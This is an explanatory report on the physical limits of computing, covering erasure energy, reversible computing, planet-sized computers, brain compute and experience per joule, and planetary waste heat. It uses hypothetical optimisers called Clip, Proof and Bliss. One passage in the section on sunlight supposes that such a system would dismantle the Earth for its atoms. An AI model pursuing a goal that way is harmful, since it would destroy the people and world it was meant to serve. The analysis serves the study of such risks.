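Proving theorems can always use more computing, so how much can be proved depends on how much energy and matter computing requires. Some operations use up free energy. Every operation also needs matter, and a given amount of matter can only compute so fast and store so much.

### The heat from erasing a bit

To erase a bit is to reset it to a standard value, say 0, whatever it was before. Two possible states become one.

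N bits that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 have W = 2^N possible arrangements, so by S = k ln W their entropy is Nk ln 2. Erasing the bits leaves only one arrangement, which has zero entropy. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least Nk ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q must be at least NkT ln 2, or kT ln 2 per bit. Since energy is conserved, something has to supply at least that much work.

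The physicist Rolf Landauer published this limit in 1961. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, derive it in much the same way, and the argument does not depend on what the memory is made of. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. At this limit, the 100 watts that a resting person gives off would be enough to erase about 3.5 × 10^22 bits a second.

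Nobody measured such a small amount of heat directly for about fifty years. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues used a laser to hold a tiny glass bead in water in either of two neighbouring traps, which made it a one-bit memory. They erased the bit by pushing the bead into one particular trap, wherever it had started, and the slower they did this, the closer the average heat came to kT ln 2. In 2014 Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer ran a similar test with a control, in which they manipulated a particle in much the same way but without reducing the number of states it might be in. They could do that reversibly, so the work needed in the main test was due to the erasure rather than to moving the particle. Single erasures sometimes took less work than the limit, which applies only to the average.

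The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, kT ln 2, is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can erase more bits per joule. Refrigerating the computer in a warm room doesn't lower the total minimum, though, because moving heat Q from a chip at T_cold to a room at T_room takes work of at least Q(T_room/T_cold − 1). Erasing a bit on the cold chip releases at least kT_cold ln 2 of heat, so erasure and refrigeration together take at least kT_room ln 2, the same as erasing the bit at room temperature.

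In space a computer can radiate its heat at a lower temperature, but the power that a surface radiates falls with the fourth power of T. Halving the temperature halves the energy per bit and requires 16 times as much radiator to get rid of the same power. (Waiting for the universe itself to get colder is another matter, which comes up later.)

### Computing without erasing

Only logical operations that lose information have to dissipate energy, as Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The mathematician John von Neumann was wrong when he speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation dissipates kT ln 2 of energy. NOT loses no information, because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so we can always work out the input from the output. AND does lose information, because it gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

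The Toffoli gate, named after one of the two inventors of computronium, computes AND without losing information. It has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate a second time restores all three original bits, and enough of these gates can carry out any computation.

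The trouble is the leftovers. A long computation of this kind fills the memory with intermediate results, and wiping them would cost what the gates had saved. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM found a way round this:

1. Run the computation forwards and keep every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the computation backwards, which returns the memory that held the intermediate results to its blank state.

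The method leaves only the original input and the answer. It takes about twice as many steps and needs enough memory to hold the intermediate results. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) cites a later result of Bennett's that reduces the extra memory to a small power of the running time.

Bennett's method could greatly reduce the number of bits Proof erases. A line of a thousand characters takes about 8,000 bits to store, so an ordinary computer might erase 10,000 bits in checking one line of a proof. With Bennett's method, Proof could check the line, add one to its score if the line is valid, and then undo everything except the change to the score. The score would take little space, because a 200-bit counter can count past 10^60.

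### What reversible computing still costs

Any answer that Proof keeps uses up blank memory, which is a resource like fuel because it stores negentropy. Bennett and colleagues point out that one bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the surroundings, and that negentropy can come from any system not yet in equilibrium, such as two bodies at different temperatures.

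Errors are hard to avoid because heat makes atoms jiggle, which occasionally flips a bit. Correcting an error turns several possible wrong states into one right state, which erases information. A machine that makes ε errors a second must therefore use at least εkT ln 2 watts to correct them.

Designers can make such errors rare by putting a higher energy barrier between 0 and 1. The chance that heat carries a bit over a barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT). At 300 K a barrier of 10^-19 joules, roughly the strength of a molecular bond, makes this factor about 3 × 10^-11. Doubling the barrier reduces it to about 10^-21. As Sandberg notes, a higher barrier needn't make a reversible machine use more energy as long as no error occurs, but it won't prevent design bugs, and cosmic rays may still cause errors.

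Computing faster also produces more entropy per step. Bennett and colleagues consider Brownian computers, in which random molecular motion carries the machine back and forth through its steps while a slight push keeps it moving forwards on average. The push produces entropy, much as friction does, and the amount per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. Running ten times slower cuts the entropy produced per step to a tenth, but if errors occur at a steady rate, there are ten times as many per step.

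A reversible computer dissipates the least energy per step at a particular speed. Suppose a step that takes time t produces total entropy a/t + bt, where a represents friction and b the rate of errors. This total reaches its minimum, 2√(ab), when t = √(a/b). To reduce that minimum tenfold, engineers would have to cut friction or the error rate by a factor of a hundred, or each of them by a factor of ten. Reversible computing can dissipate far less than kT ln 2 per operation if a and b are small enough, but never zero.

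Interacting with the outside world takes extra energy, because a machine can't clear a measurement from its memory by reversing the events it measured. This would affect Clip, which has to dig up iron, more than Proof, which could ignore the outside world most of the time.

### How fast a kilogram can compute

The Landauer limit applies to energy that a computer uses up. Another limit, on speed, depends on how much energy the computer *contains*, even if it never uses any up. Margolus, the other inventor of computronium, and Lev Levitin proved that a system whose average energy is E above its lowest state takes at least h/(4E) to reach a state fully distinguishable from its current one, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer can perform at most 4E/h operations a second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule it contains.

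Parallel computing doesn't raise the total number of operations per second that a given amount of energy allows. If we split the same energy among twice as many logic gates, each gate runs at half the speed. Some quantum algorithms can apparently get around this limit, so it is safer to read it as a limit on ordinary logical steps than on all computing.

Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962. His limit for a computer of mass m is mc²/h bits per second, or about 1.4 × 10^50 for each kilogram. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle. The Margolus–Levitin limit has a better foundation and is four times higher when applied to the computer's entire mass-energy.

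For storage, Jacob Bekenstein derived a bound on the information in a sphere of radius R that contains energy E:

I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

where ħ is h divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. For a mass of M kilograms and a radius of R metres, this is about 2.6 × 10^43 × MR bits. One kilogram in a one-litre sphere could then hold up to 1.6 × 10^42 bits. The bound is extremely loose for anything we might build. Sandberg calculates that it would allow a single hydrogen atom to hold four million bits.

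Lloyd combined the speed limit with a tighter estimate of storage to describe the "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. Its mass-energy is 9 × 10^16 joules, so it could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Its memory can't exceed its maximum entropy, which Lloyd estimated at about 2 × 10^31 bits by treating the whole kilogram as radiation.

Almost all the energy in an ordinary computer is in the mass of its atoms, where it does no computing. Lloyd's figures for the laptop assume that all of this energy is used, which would require turning the matter into radiation at nearly 600 million kelvin. He compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. A working machine would have to confine this radiation to one litre, control it so that it carried out a program, and remove errors. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors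 would require about 4 × 10^26 watts to flow through the machine, slightly more than the Sun's entire output.

Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful, though still very optimistic. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and that bit could change 10^15 times a second, the kilogram would perform 10^40 operations a second. Much faster switching would break chemical bonds. But if every operation erased a bit at 300 K, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, over a hundred times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The computation would therefore have to be almost perfectly reversible or enormously slower. A scenario that multiplies a planet's mass by Lloyd's operations per kilogram does not account for removing this heat.

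### A computer the size of a planet

Sandberg looked at what happens when a computer gets bigger instead of denser. The main difficulties for a planet-sized computer, which he calls a "Jupiter brain", are heat, gravity and distance.

A larger spherical computer has less surface for each cubic metre inside it, so it gets hotter. Suppose it produces as much heat per cubic metre as a resting human body, about 1,400 watts, and cools only by radiating from its surface. It would reach 600 K at a radius of about 15 metres, and simulations that Sandberg cites suggest that molecular gears begin to fail somewhere between 600 and 1,000 K. Coolant pipes, large radiators, or splitting the computer into many separate pieces would help, but these measures use matter and lengthen the connections.

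His worked example, Zeus, is an almost solid sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It couldn't be much larger at that density, because at a radius of about 9,800 kilometres the pressure in the centre would crush diamond. Zeus runs at 4 K, which makes thermal errors very rare. But at that temperature it can radiate only about 10^10 watts, roughly the output of ten large power stations, which is enough for 2.6 × 10^32 erasures a second. At 300 K, the same surface could radiate nearly 5 × 10^17 watts and support about 1.6 × 10^38 erasures a second. A cold planet-sized computer therefore makes sense only if nearly all its work is reversible.

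Zeus's processors switch once every picosecond, a trillionth of a second, and light travels only 0.3 millimetres in that time. Sandberg therefore divides Zeus into units of about that size and joins them with optical links. In his layout the links fill nearly the whole sphere, and the processors form a layer only 1,350 metres thick around the outside, less than a two-thousandth of the volume. A signal takes 0.03 seconds to travel from the centre to the surface, and each processor could switch 30 billion times in that period.

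How much communication delay matters depends on the task. If every step needed a result from the far side of the planet, Zeus would spend nearly all its time waiting. Proof can give each region its own proofs to check and rarely needs to send anything far, so it could replace most of the wiring with processors, though it would then have more heat to remove.

### How far chips are from the limit

Manufacturers don't publish the energy their chips use per erased bit, so any comparison with the Landauer limit depends on what we count. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, uses a 2017 figure of about 10^-17 joules per switching event, roughly 3,500 times the limit. The figure leaves out much of what a working computer does, including moving data.

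Nvidia rates the B200, one of the main chips for AI work in 2025, at about 2.2 × 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second for 1,000 watts. Each operation, a multiplication or an addition, takes about 4.4 × 10^-13 joules, or 150 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. But each one involves many operations on single bits. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) estimates how many by squaring the number of bits, which gives 256 for a sixteen-bit operation. By that estimate, the chip uses about 600,000 times the Landauer limit per bit operation.

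That figure is optimistic because it assumes that the chip runs at its top speed and leaves out the energy used to cool the building. Scharf and Witkowski put an average modern computer millions of times above the limit. A million is a reasonable round estimate for present hardware, though counting differently could easily raise or lower it tenfold.

Living cells come much closer to the minimum than chips do. When a cell builds a protein, it picks each amino acid from 20 kinds, a choice worth about 4.3 bits. That choice requires at least about 1.2 × 10^-20 joules, and according to figures that Scharf and Witkowski cite, the cell uses about 3.2 × 10^-19, or 26 times as much. The cell is far slower than a chip, so this isn't a fair comparison, but it shows that working machinery made of ordinary molecules can get within a factor of a hundred of the minimum.

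Much of the gap comes from how chips store and move bits. They use many electrons for each bit, which makes them reliable and easier to manufacture, and they normally turn each signal's energy into heat after using it. Reversible chips are designed to recover that energy by gradually moving charge in and out of the circuit. Lloyd reported that early circuits of this kind used considerably less energy than conventional ones. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing announced a test chip that recovered some of the energy in its circuits. So energy recovery works in silicon, but this small test circuit is still very far from a full processor that uses less than kT ln 2 per operation.

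### What the Sun's output would buy

If Proof used the Sun's entire output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, to erase bits at 300 K, it could erase up to about 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second, since erasing each bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Scharf and Witkowski get about 10^47 for a computer at 290 K that turns 90% of the sunlight into useful work.

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, gives a more careful formula for the maximum rate:

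r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T_sun)

L is the Sun's output and T_sun is its surface temperature. The last factor is the usual limit on the work an engine can get from heat. The 4/3 accounts for the computer losing its heat as radiation, since a joule of thermal radiation from a surface at temperature T carries 4/3 as much entropy as a joule that simply flows into surroundings at T. At 300 K the formula gives about 1.7 × 10^47 bits a second, so the simpler figure of 1.3 × 10^47 is slightly too low to be a strict maximum, but it's close enough for judging a scenario.

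With hardware a million times above the limit, the same sunlight would pay for only 1.3 × 10^41 erasures a second. At 10,000 erasures for each line it checks, Proof's score would grow as follows:

| How Proof computes | Bits erased per second | Lines checked per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computing at a million times the limit | 1.3 × 10^41 | 1.3 × 10^37 |
| Ordinary computing at the limit | 1.3 × 10^47 | 1.3 × 10^43 |
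| Reversible computing, one error in 10^15 operations | 1.3 × 10^47 | 6.5 × 10^57 |

In the last row, Proof erases only its errors, and each line takes 20,000 operations because the machine has to run forwards and then backwards. The error rate is illustrative, and the row leaves out friction, which might well use more energy than erasing the errors does. Wright is also cautious about reversible computing, and observes that such a machine would still have to dispose of the entropy from its errors.

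The reversible computing in the third row also needs far more matter. At one bit per atomic nucleus and a billion operations per bit each second, about the pace of a present-day processor, a kilogram performs 10^34 operations a second. At that rate, ordinary computing at the Landauer limit would need about 10^13 kilograms of processors to use all the sunlight, roughly the mass of a rock two kilometres across, plus a vastly greater area of collectors and radiators. The reversible version performs 1.3 × 10^62 operations a second and would need about 10^28 kilograms, around five times the mass of all the planets together. At Lloyd's much faster rate of 10^15 operations per bit each second, it would need a sixth of the Moon's mass.

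So far in this report, Proof has seemed to need energy but little bulk matter. That is true for ordinary computing. If Proof learned to compute reversibly at speeds anywhere near today's, it would use up the matter in the planets before it used all the available sunlight. It would then have as much reason as Clip to take the Earth apart for its atoms.

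## The price of experience: how much feeling a joule might buy

We could calculate the energy needed for Proof's product because checking a line of a proof takes a known number of bit operations. Nobody knows how many operations a second of pleasure takes, or whether operations are the right thing to count. To assess Bliss, we still need an estimate of how much pleasure a joule can produce. The best place to start is the human brain, which certainly feels things and runs on about 20 watts.

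Let a *brain-second* be one second of what a human brain feels at its happiest. Living tissue needs 20 joules to produce one, so a joule provides a twentieth of a second. The Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts could run about 2 × 10^25 brains at once. This assumes that Bliss keeps the brains alive without bodies and turns sunlight into their fuel without losses. A resting body uses about 100 watts, so keeping the bodies would cut the number to a fifth.

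### Counting a brain's operations

To estimate how much energy it takes to produce pleasure on a computer, Bliss has to know how much computing a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and judged 10^13 to 10^17 arithmetic operations a second to be a plausible range.

The estimate comes mostly from multiplying the number of synapses, the junctions between neurons, by how often each receives a signal and how many operations each signal requires. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second, and Carlsmith allowed one to 100 operations for each. He thought 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at its tasks, and gave less than a 10% chance that more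 than 10^21 would be needed. He also warned that neuroscientists had reached no consensus on this.

The true figure could be much higher. If a simulation has to update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a signal arrives, it needs at least 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second. Carlsmith also discusses a network that David Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one detailed model neuron. The network used about 10^10 operations a second, and at that rate the brain's 10^11 neurons would need 10^21.

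Counting parts can also give far too high a figure. The V100, an older Nvidia chip, has 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 operations a second, but it performs about 10^14. Counting a brain's parts may overestimate its computation in the same way, since brains seem to use large groups of noisy neurons to represent a single quantity.

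A more serious problem for Bliss is that Carlsmith was estimating what it takes to match the brain's *performance*. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes an enormous number of neural signals, while a chip does it in one operation. That shortcut is fine if you only want the answer. But if pleasure depends on how the brain reaches its answers, a system that takes such shortcuts could do everything a person does without feeling anything.

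With that warning, we can estimate how many brains' worth of computing the Sun could power. For present hardware, I use the B200 chip from the previous section, which performs about 2.2 × 10^12 operations per joule. For the Landauer limit, we also need the number of bits each operation erases. Carlsmith calculates that 20 watts could power about 7 × 10^21 operations per second if each erased one bit, but only about 10^19 with the kind of multiplying circuit that chips now use. That implies about 700 erasures per operation, which I use here.

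| Hardware | If a brain does 10^13 operations a second | 10^15 | 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living brain tissue | 2 × 10^25 brains | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^21 |
| Ordinary computing at the Landauer limit | 2 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^27 |

If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, the B200 needs about 450 watts to do the same work, so a joule powers about two milliseconds of pleasure. A joule would power about 20 milliseconds on a chip ten times as efficient, and about eight minutes on a computer at the Landauer limit. But if a brain does 10^21 operations a second, even a computer at the limit would need about 2,000 watts to match it, and Bliss would get more pleasure per joule by growing brains.

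### How much of a mind can go before the pleasure does?

Bliss doesn't need a whole person. As Bostrom suggested, it might keep only the circuitry that produces pleasure. Carlsmith collects several medical cases that offer some evidence of how much a brain can lose. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet some people born without one reportedly have little or no intellectual impairment (other researchers dispute this). However, it uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy, so removing it would save Bliss very little energy. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half the brain to stop severe seizures. In one study of 53 such patients, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of them.

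These cases might justify doubling the number of minds, but they come nowhere near justifying a millionfold increase, and IQ is a poor measure of pleasure. A millionth of a human brain is about 100,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fruit fly has. If a circuit that small could feel pleasure as intensely as a person does, the Sun could power a million times as many minds. The circuit would have to feel that pleasure without any of the machinery that normally responds to it.

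It may not make sense to ask what fraction of a brain is enough for pleasure. When Carlsmith tries to estimate how much of the brain's visual system an image-recognition program replaces, he compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear that any answer is right, even "at least a millionth". The same may be true of pleasure if it depends on what the rest of the mind does with a signal from the reward circuit.

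Replacing computation with stored answers is another risky way to save energy. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson imagines a table that lists a brain's response to every possible sequence of stimuli. The table would be far bigger than the observable universe, but suppose it existed and produced consciousness. If it did so even when nobody looked anything up, Bliss could stop spending energy on running minds. That seems absurd to me. Yet a small table that replaces one common calculation seems harmless, and nobody can say how much computation tables can replace before the feeling disappears.

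### Do identical copies count?

Once Bliss has found the mind that gives the most pleasure per joule, it will want to run that mind everywhere. Whether the extra copies add pleasure depends on whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences that feel the same or produce a single experience between them. Bostrom (2006), who raised this question in *Quantity of experience*, calls the first view *duplication* and the second *unification*.

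Bostrom defends Duplication. If Unification were true, you could copy a brain in agony without adding any pain to the world. Your brain might also stop producing new experience tonight because it had entered a state that a brain in a distant galaxy was in long ago. And if the universe is infinite, as he thinks likely, every possible brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already, so on Unification nobody could cause pain or pleasure. He finds it much more plausible that people can cause both.

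A mailing-list contributor who signs as Bruno (2008) called the argument from an infinite universe wishful thinking. He thought ethics could survive even if every experience occurs, because some histories are rarer than others. He has a point, because a view could make ethics pointless and still be true. But by counting some histories as rarer than others, he already treats repeated experiences as adding up, which is close to Duplication. I think Bostrom has the better case, mostly because it is hard to believe that faraway brains could stop you from feeling pain.

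If he's wrong and Unification is right, Bliss could fill the solar system with identical minds and produce only one experience that counts. Varying 98 yes-or-no details would be enough to give each of 2 × 10^29 minds a different experience, but a mind without memory, senses or language may not have that many details to vary. Stripping the minds down to bare pleasure could therefore greatly reduce the number that count.

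If Bostrom is right, we still need to know when one mind becomes two. He imagines a conscious mind running on a computer made of copper wires. Someone slides a sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, so that each half can compute independently. Bostrom argues that the second experience begins then, before anyone moves the halves apart. A system maximizing bliss would therefore use the thinnest wires that work, since a thick wire carries one mind where several could fit. It couldn't keep slicing forever, because each slice that erases bits must separately use at least the Landauer minimum energy per bit.

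The slices would also get less reliable as their signals got weaker. Bostrom considers a computer whose logic gates are partly random but happen, on one lucky run, to give every correct output. As the gates become more random, there is no obvious point at which the experience vanishes. He suggests that its *quantity* shrinks while its character stays the same, so a machine might produce 0.85 of a mind. The idea is strange, but Bliss would have to consider it before using less reliable components to save energy.

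### Does a faster mind feel more per second?

Electronic signals travel millions of times faster than signals between neurons, so a simulated brain might go through several human lifetimes in an afternoon. If each of those lifetimes counts in full, speed doesn't change how much pleasure a joule produces. A mind that runs a million times faster produces a million times as much pleasure per second, but it also uses about a million times the power if the energy per operation stays the same.

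In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen (2023) argues that we have no good reason to measure pleasure or pain by how long it seems to last. On one theory he considers, time seems to slow down, as people report after car crashes, when your thoughts speed up relative to events around you. This fits an experiment in which people in frightening free fall showed no sign of seeing events in finer detail. But a pain doesn't seem any worse just because your other thoughts speed up.

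Another theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that more frames make an event feel longer. Mogensen replies that a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and we couldn't measure its pain by counting frames. Extra frames could matter if they filled unconscious gaps between the existing ones. But if each frame lasted 10 milliseconds and each gap 90, filling every gap would multiply the pain by ten at most. A millionfold gain would be possible only if we were conscious for just a millionth of our waking lives.

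Many people find a different argument more persuasive. Suppose someone records every detail of a woman's brain activity over her lifetime and runs the recording as a simulation, in an hour on one computer and over decades on another. If the simulation is conscious, the simulated woman seems to live the same life each time and can't tell the difference, so it seems that both runs must contain the same amount of pleasure.

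Mogensen answers that to say she "can't tell the difference", we must first choose whether to match moments in the two runs by the clock or by how far through her life she is. He also describes a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain. If we match each moment of a one-second pain with the moment twice as far into a two-second pain, the mind can't tell the two moments in any pair apart, yet the longer pain is still worse.

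This shows that being unable to tell two experiences apart isn't enough to make them equally bad. But the longer pain also involves twice as much mental activity, whereas the fast and slow simulations involve the same amount. Someone could argue that the amount of mental activity matters, rather than how long it lasts in felt time or clock time. Mogensen allows that neither kind of duration may matter fundamentally. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the choice between clock time and felt time as an open question.

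If experience is measured by clock time, Bliss should run its minds as slowly as it can. A mind running at a thousandth of normal speed uses about a thousandth of the power and enjoys as many seconds of pleasure by the clock, so the same sunlight supports a thousand times as many minds. They would need a thousand times as much hardware, so Bliss would start to run short of matter before energy, like Proof with reversible computing. Aaronson mentions an old thought experiment in which everyone on Earth simulates one neuron by passing around pieces of paper, taking years to simulate one second of thought. By the clock, a moment of joy in that brain would last years. I find this harder to believe than the idea that fast minds have more experience, but neither is close to certain.

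### Does silicon feel anything?

So far we've assumed that a computer running the right program has feelings. *Functionalists* think it does, because they think a mind depends on what its parts do, not what they are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers defends something close to this with a thought experiment about a man named Joe. Surgeons replace Joe's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that send the same signals in response to the same inputs, and Joe goes on saying that he sees bright red. It would be odd if his experience vanished at one particular neuron, or if it faded to a murky pink while he sincerely insisted that it was bright, so Chalmers concludes that it probably doesn't change at all. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* disagrees sharply with Chalmers about what consciousness is but accepts that the example works just as well if you explain consciousness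 in purely physical terms.

Bostrom's partial minds expose a gap in Chalmers's argument, because Joe's experience could shrink in quantity without changing in quality, leaving him nothing to notice. Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only a computer that copies every effect a brain's neurons have on one another. It gives no reason to think there would be experience in the stripped-down circuits that would let Bliss produce pleasure with little energy.

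In other theories, the material matters. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, ties consciousness to how the physical parts of a system affect one another, regardless of the program it runs. Its supporters think an ordinary digital computer would feel next to nothing, even while simulating a brain perfectly. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a *biological naturalist*, thinks consciousness may depend on processes found in living things. Aaronson objects that John Searle's older version of this view credits brains with special causal powers without explaining what they are.

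Bliss could still succeed under these theories. If only living tissue feels, Bliss can grow tissue and run 2 × 10^25 brains. If feeling depends on the wiring, it can build computers with different wiring, though nobody knows how much energy they would need. It would be a disaster if digital hardware feels nothing but Bliss's definition of pleasure counts its activity as pleasure.

### Pleasure that leaves no trace

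A system that proves theorems can avoid most of the energy use that Landauer's principle requires for erasing information, by computing reversibly and keeping only the result. A system that produces bliss wouldn't need to keep even a result. It could run a happy mind forwards for an hour, run it backwards to the start, and begin again.

Would this count as an hour of happiness? Aaronson asks whether the mind would have the same thoughts a second time during the reverse run, or whether there would be no experience at all, since the whole process ends where it began. He repeats a story from the physicist John Preskill, in which people ask an intelligent quantum computer what it felt like to factor a large number. It replies that it might have known before, but now it can't remember. Complete reversal removes any memory that the mind could report. *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*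 proposes a very challenging experiment of this kind, in which physicists would reverse an observation made by a human-level AI on a quantum computer. The experiment would test ideas about quantum mechanics, but the AI couldn't tell anyone afterwards whether the reversed observation had felt like something.

Aaronson explores the idea that consciousness requires *irreversible decoherence*, which roughly means that quantum events keep leaving traces in their surroundings that nobody can gather up again. A conscious system would have to constantly amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting, large-scale records. A perfectly reversible computer makes no such records while it runs, so on this view it would feel nothing. It would also be impossible to reliably make exact copies of a conscious mind, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, so the puzzle about identical minds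 would mostly go away.

If he's right, Bliss has to use energy on irreversible events that Proof can avoid, which could greatly reduce the number of brains the Sun can power. Suppose reversible hardware makes one error in 10^15 bit operations, the illustrative rate we used for Proof. A brain-second takes about 1.4 × 10^18 bit operations, including the reverse run, and so produces about 1,400 errors. If Bliss had to erase only those errors, the Sun could power about 9 × 10^43 brains, compared with 2 × 10^29 for ordinary computing at the Landauer limit. As with Proof, this estimate ignores friction, and at the speed of today's processors the hardware would take more matter than all the planets contain.

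This idea is very speculative. Aaronson introduced his talk as entertainment only, and admitted that he had no argument from first principles that convinced him. His main evidence is that the idea would dissolve several puzzles at once. It doesn't specify how many irreversible events a second of experience needs, so the extra energy required could be anything from trivial to far above the Landauer limit. Erasing bits also might not be enough. An ordinary computer gives off plenty of heat, but engineers design it so that microscopic fluctuations don't affect what it computes, and Aaronson's condition seems to require that they do.

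Without some condition like his, I see no good reason to deny that the forward run contains experience. The machine goes through the same states whether or not someone later reverses it, and it would be very odd if a technician's actions tomorrow could mean that the pain you feel now never happened.

*if superpositions can suffer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, conjectures that a quantum computer's capacity for welfare might grow exponentially with its size, in which case every figure here could be far too low. But a quantum computer works only while it keeps decoherence under control, and under Aaronson's condition it would have no experience while it does so. I wouldn't put much weight on either conjecture.

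### The resulting range

The table below uses 10^15 operations a second for a digital brain. It counts every copy and measures pleasure by how much a mind experiences. If identical experiences counted only once, any row of identical minds would count as a single mind. If pleasure were measured by clock time instead, running digital minds a thousand times slower would multiply their rows by a thousand.

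| What Bliss builds, and what feels | Brains' worth of pleasure from the Sun's output | Pleasure per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds, which feel nothing | 0 | None |
| Digital minds on chips like the B200, which feel | 8 × 10^23 | 2 milliseconds |
| Living brains | 2 × 10^25 | 0.05 seconds |
| Digital minds at the Landauer limit, which feel | 2 × 10^29 | 8 minutes |
| The same, if a millionth of a brain is enough | 2 × 10^35 | 16 years |
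| The same, if reversible computing also feels | 9 × 10^49 | 8 × 10^15 years |

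## Converting the Earth's surface: the limit set by heat

Clip, Proof and Bliss would start on the Earth, where they could use only a tiny part of the Sun's output, but they wouldn't run short of fuel. Seawater contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that releases energy when its nuclei fuse. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the energy available from the oceans' deuterium at about 1.6 × 10^31 joules. That would last 25 billion years at humanity's present rate of use, about 2 × 10^13 watts.

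The harder problem is getting rid of the energy after it is used. Nearly all the energy a machine uses becomes heat, and the Earth can lose large amounts of heat only by radiating it into space. If an optimiser burned all the deuterium in a single year, it would release 5 × 10^23 watts. To radiate heat that fast, the Earth's surface would have to be over 11,000 K, about twice as hot as the surface of the Sun.

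### The planet's heat balance

A planet's temperature holds steady when it radiates as much power as it takes in:

4πR²εσT⁴ = absorbed sunlight + waste heat

R is the planet's radius, so 4πR² is its surface area. T is the surface temperature, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per K⁴. ε is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that escapes to space. For the Earth it is about 0.61, because greenhouse gases send much of the surface's heat back down.

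The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or roughly 240 watts per square metre, and its surface averages 288 K. Suppose an optimiser adds waste heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight (1.2 × 10^15 watts). The surface must then radiate 1% more. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the surface temperature has to rise only by a factor of 1.01^(1/4), which is an increase of about 0.7 K.

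Feedbacks would probably raise the 0.7 K of warming to about 2 K. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground that absorbs more light. One percent of the absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre, while *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the greenhouse effect that people have added so far at 2.7 watts per square metre.

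| Waste heat in watts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 (all human energy use today) | 0.02% | 0.01 K |
| 1.2 × 10^15 | 1% | 0.7 K |
| 1.0 × 10^16 | 9% | 6 K |
| 8.7 × 10^16 | 72% | 42 K |
| 2.2 × 10^17 | 180% | 85 K, to the boiling point of water |

Balbi and Lingam chose warming of 6 K and 42 K as thresholds. Ecological models suggest that a rapid warming of 6 K might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. Warming of 42 K would bring the surface to about 330 K, where enough water vapour may rise high into the atmosphere for the planet to start losing its water.

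The lower rows of the table are probably too optimistic, since they hold ε fixed and a humid atmosphere lets less heat out. Climate models suggest that a very humid Earth could radiate only about 300 watts per square metre, however hot its surface got. If so, waste heat equal to a quarter of the absorbed sunlight might cause runaway heating, with most of the heat coming from the Sun.

The amount of added heat also depends on the energy source. Coal, uranium and deuterium release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the ground or the sea, while a solar panel mostly uses light that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam point out that panels still add heat, because they absorb light that would have been reflected into space. The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, so a perfectly black panel adds about 0.3 joules of heat for each joule it collects. Covering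 the whole planet with such panels would warm it by about 27 K and leave no light for plants.

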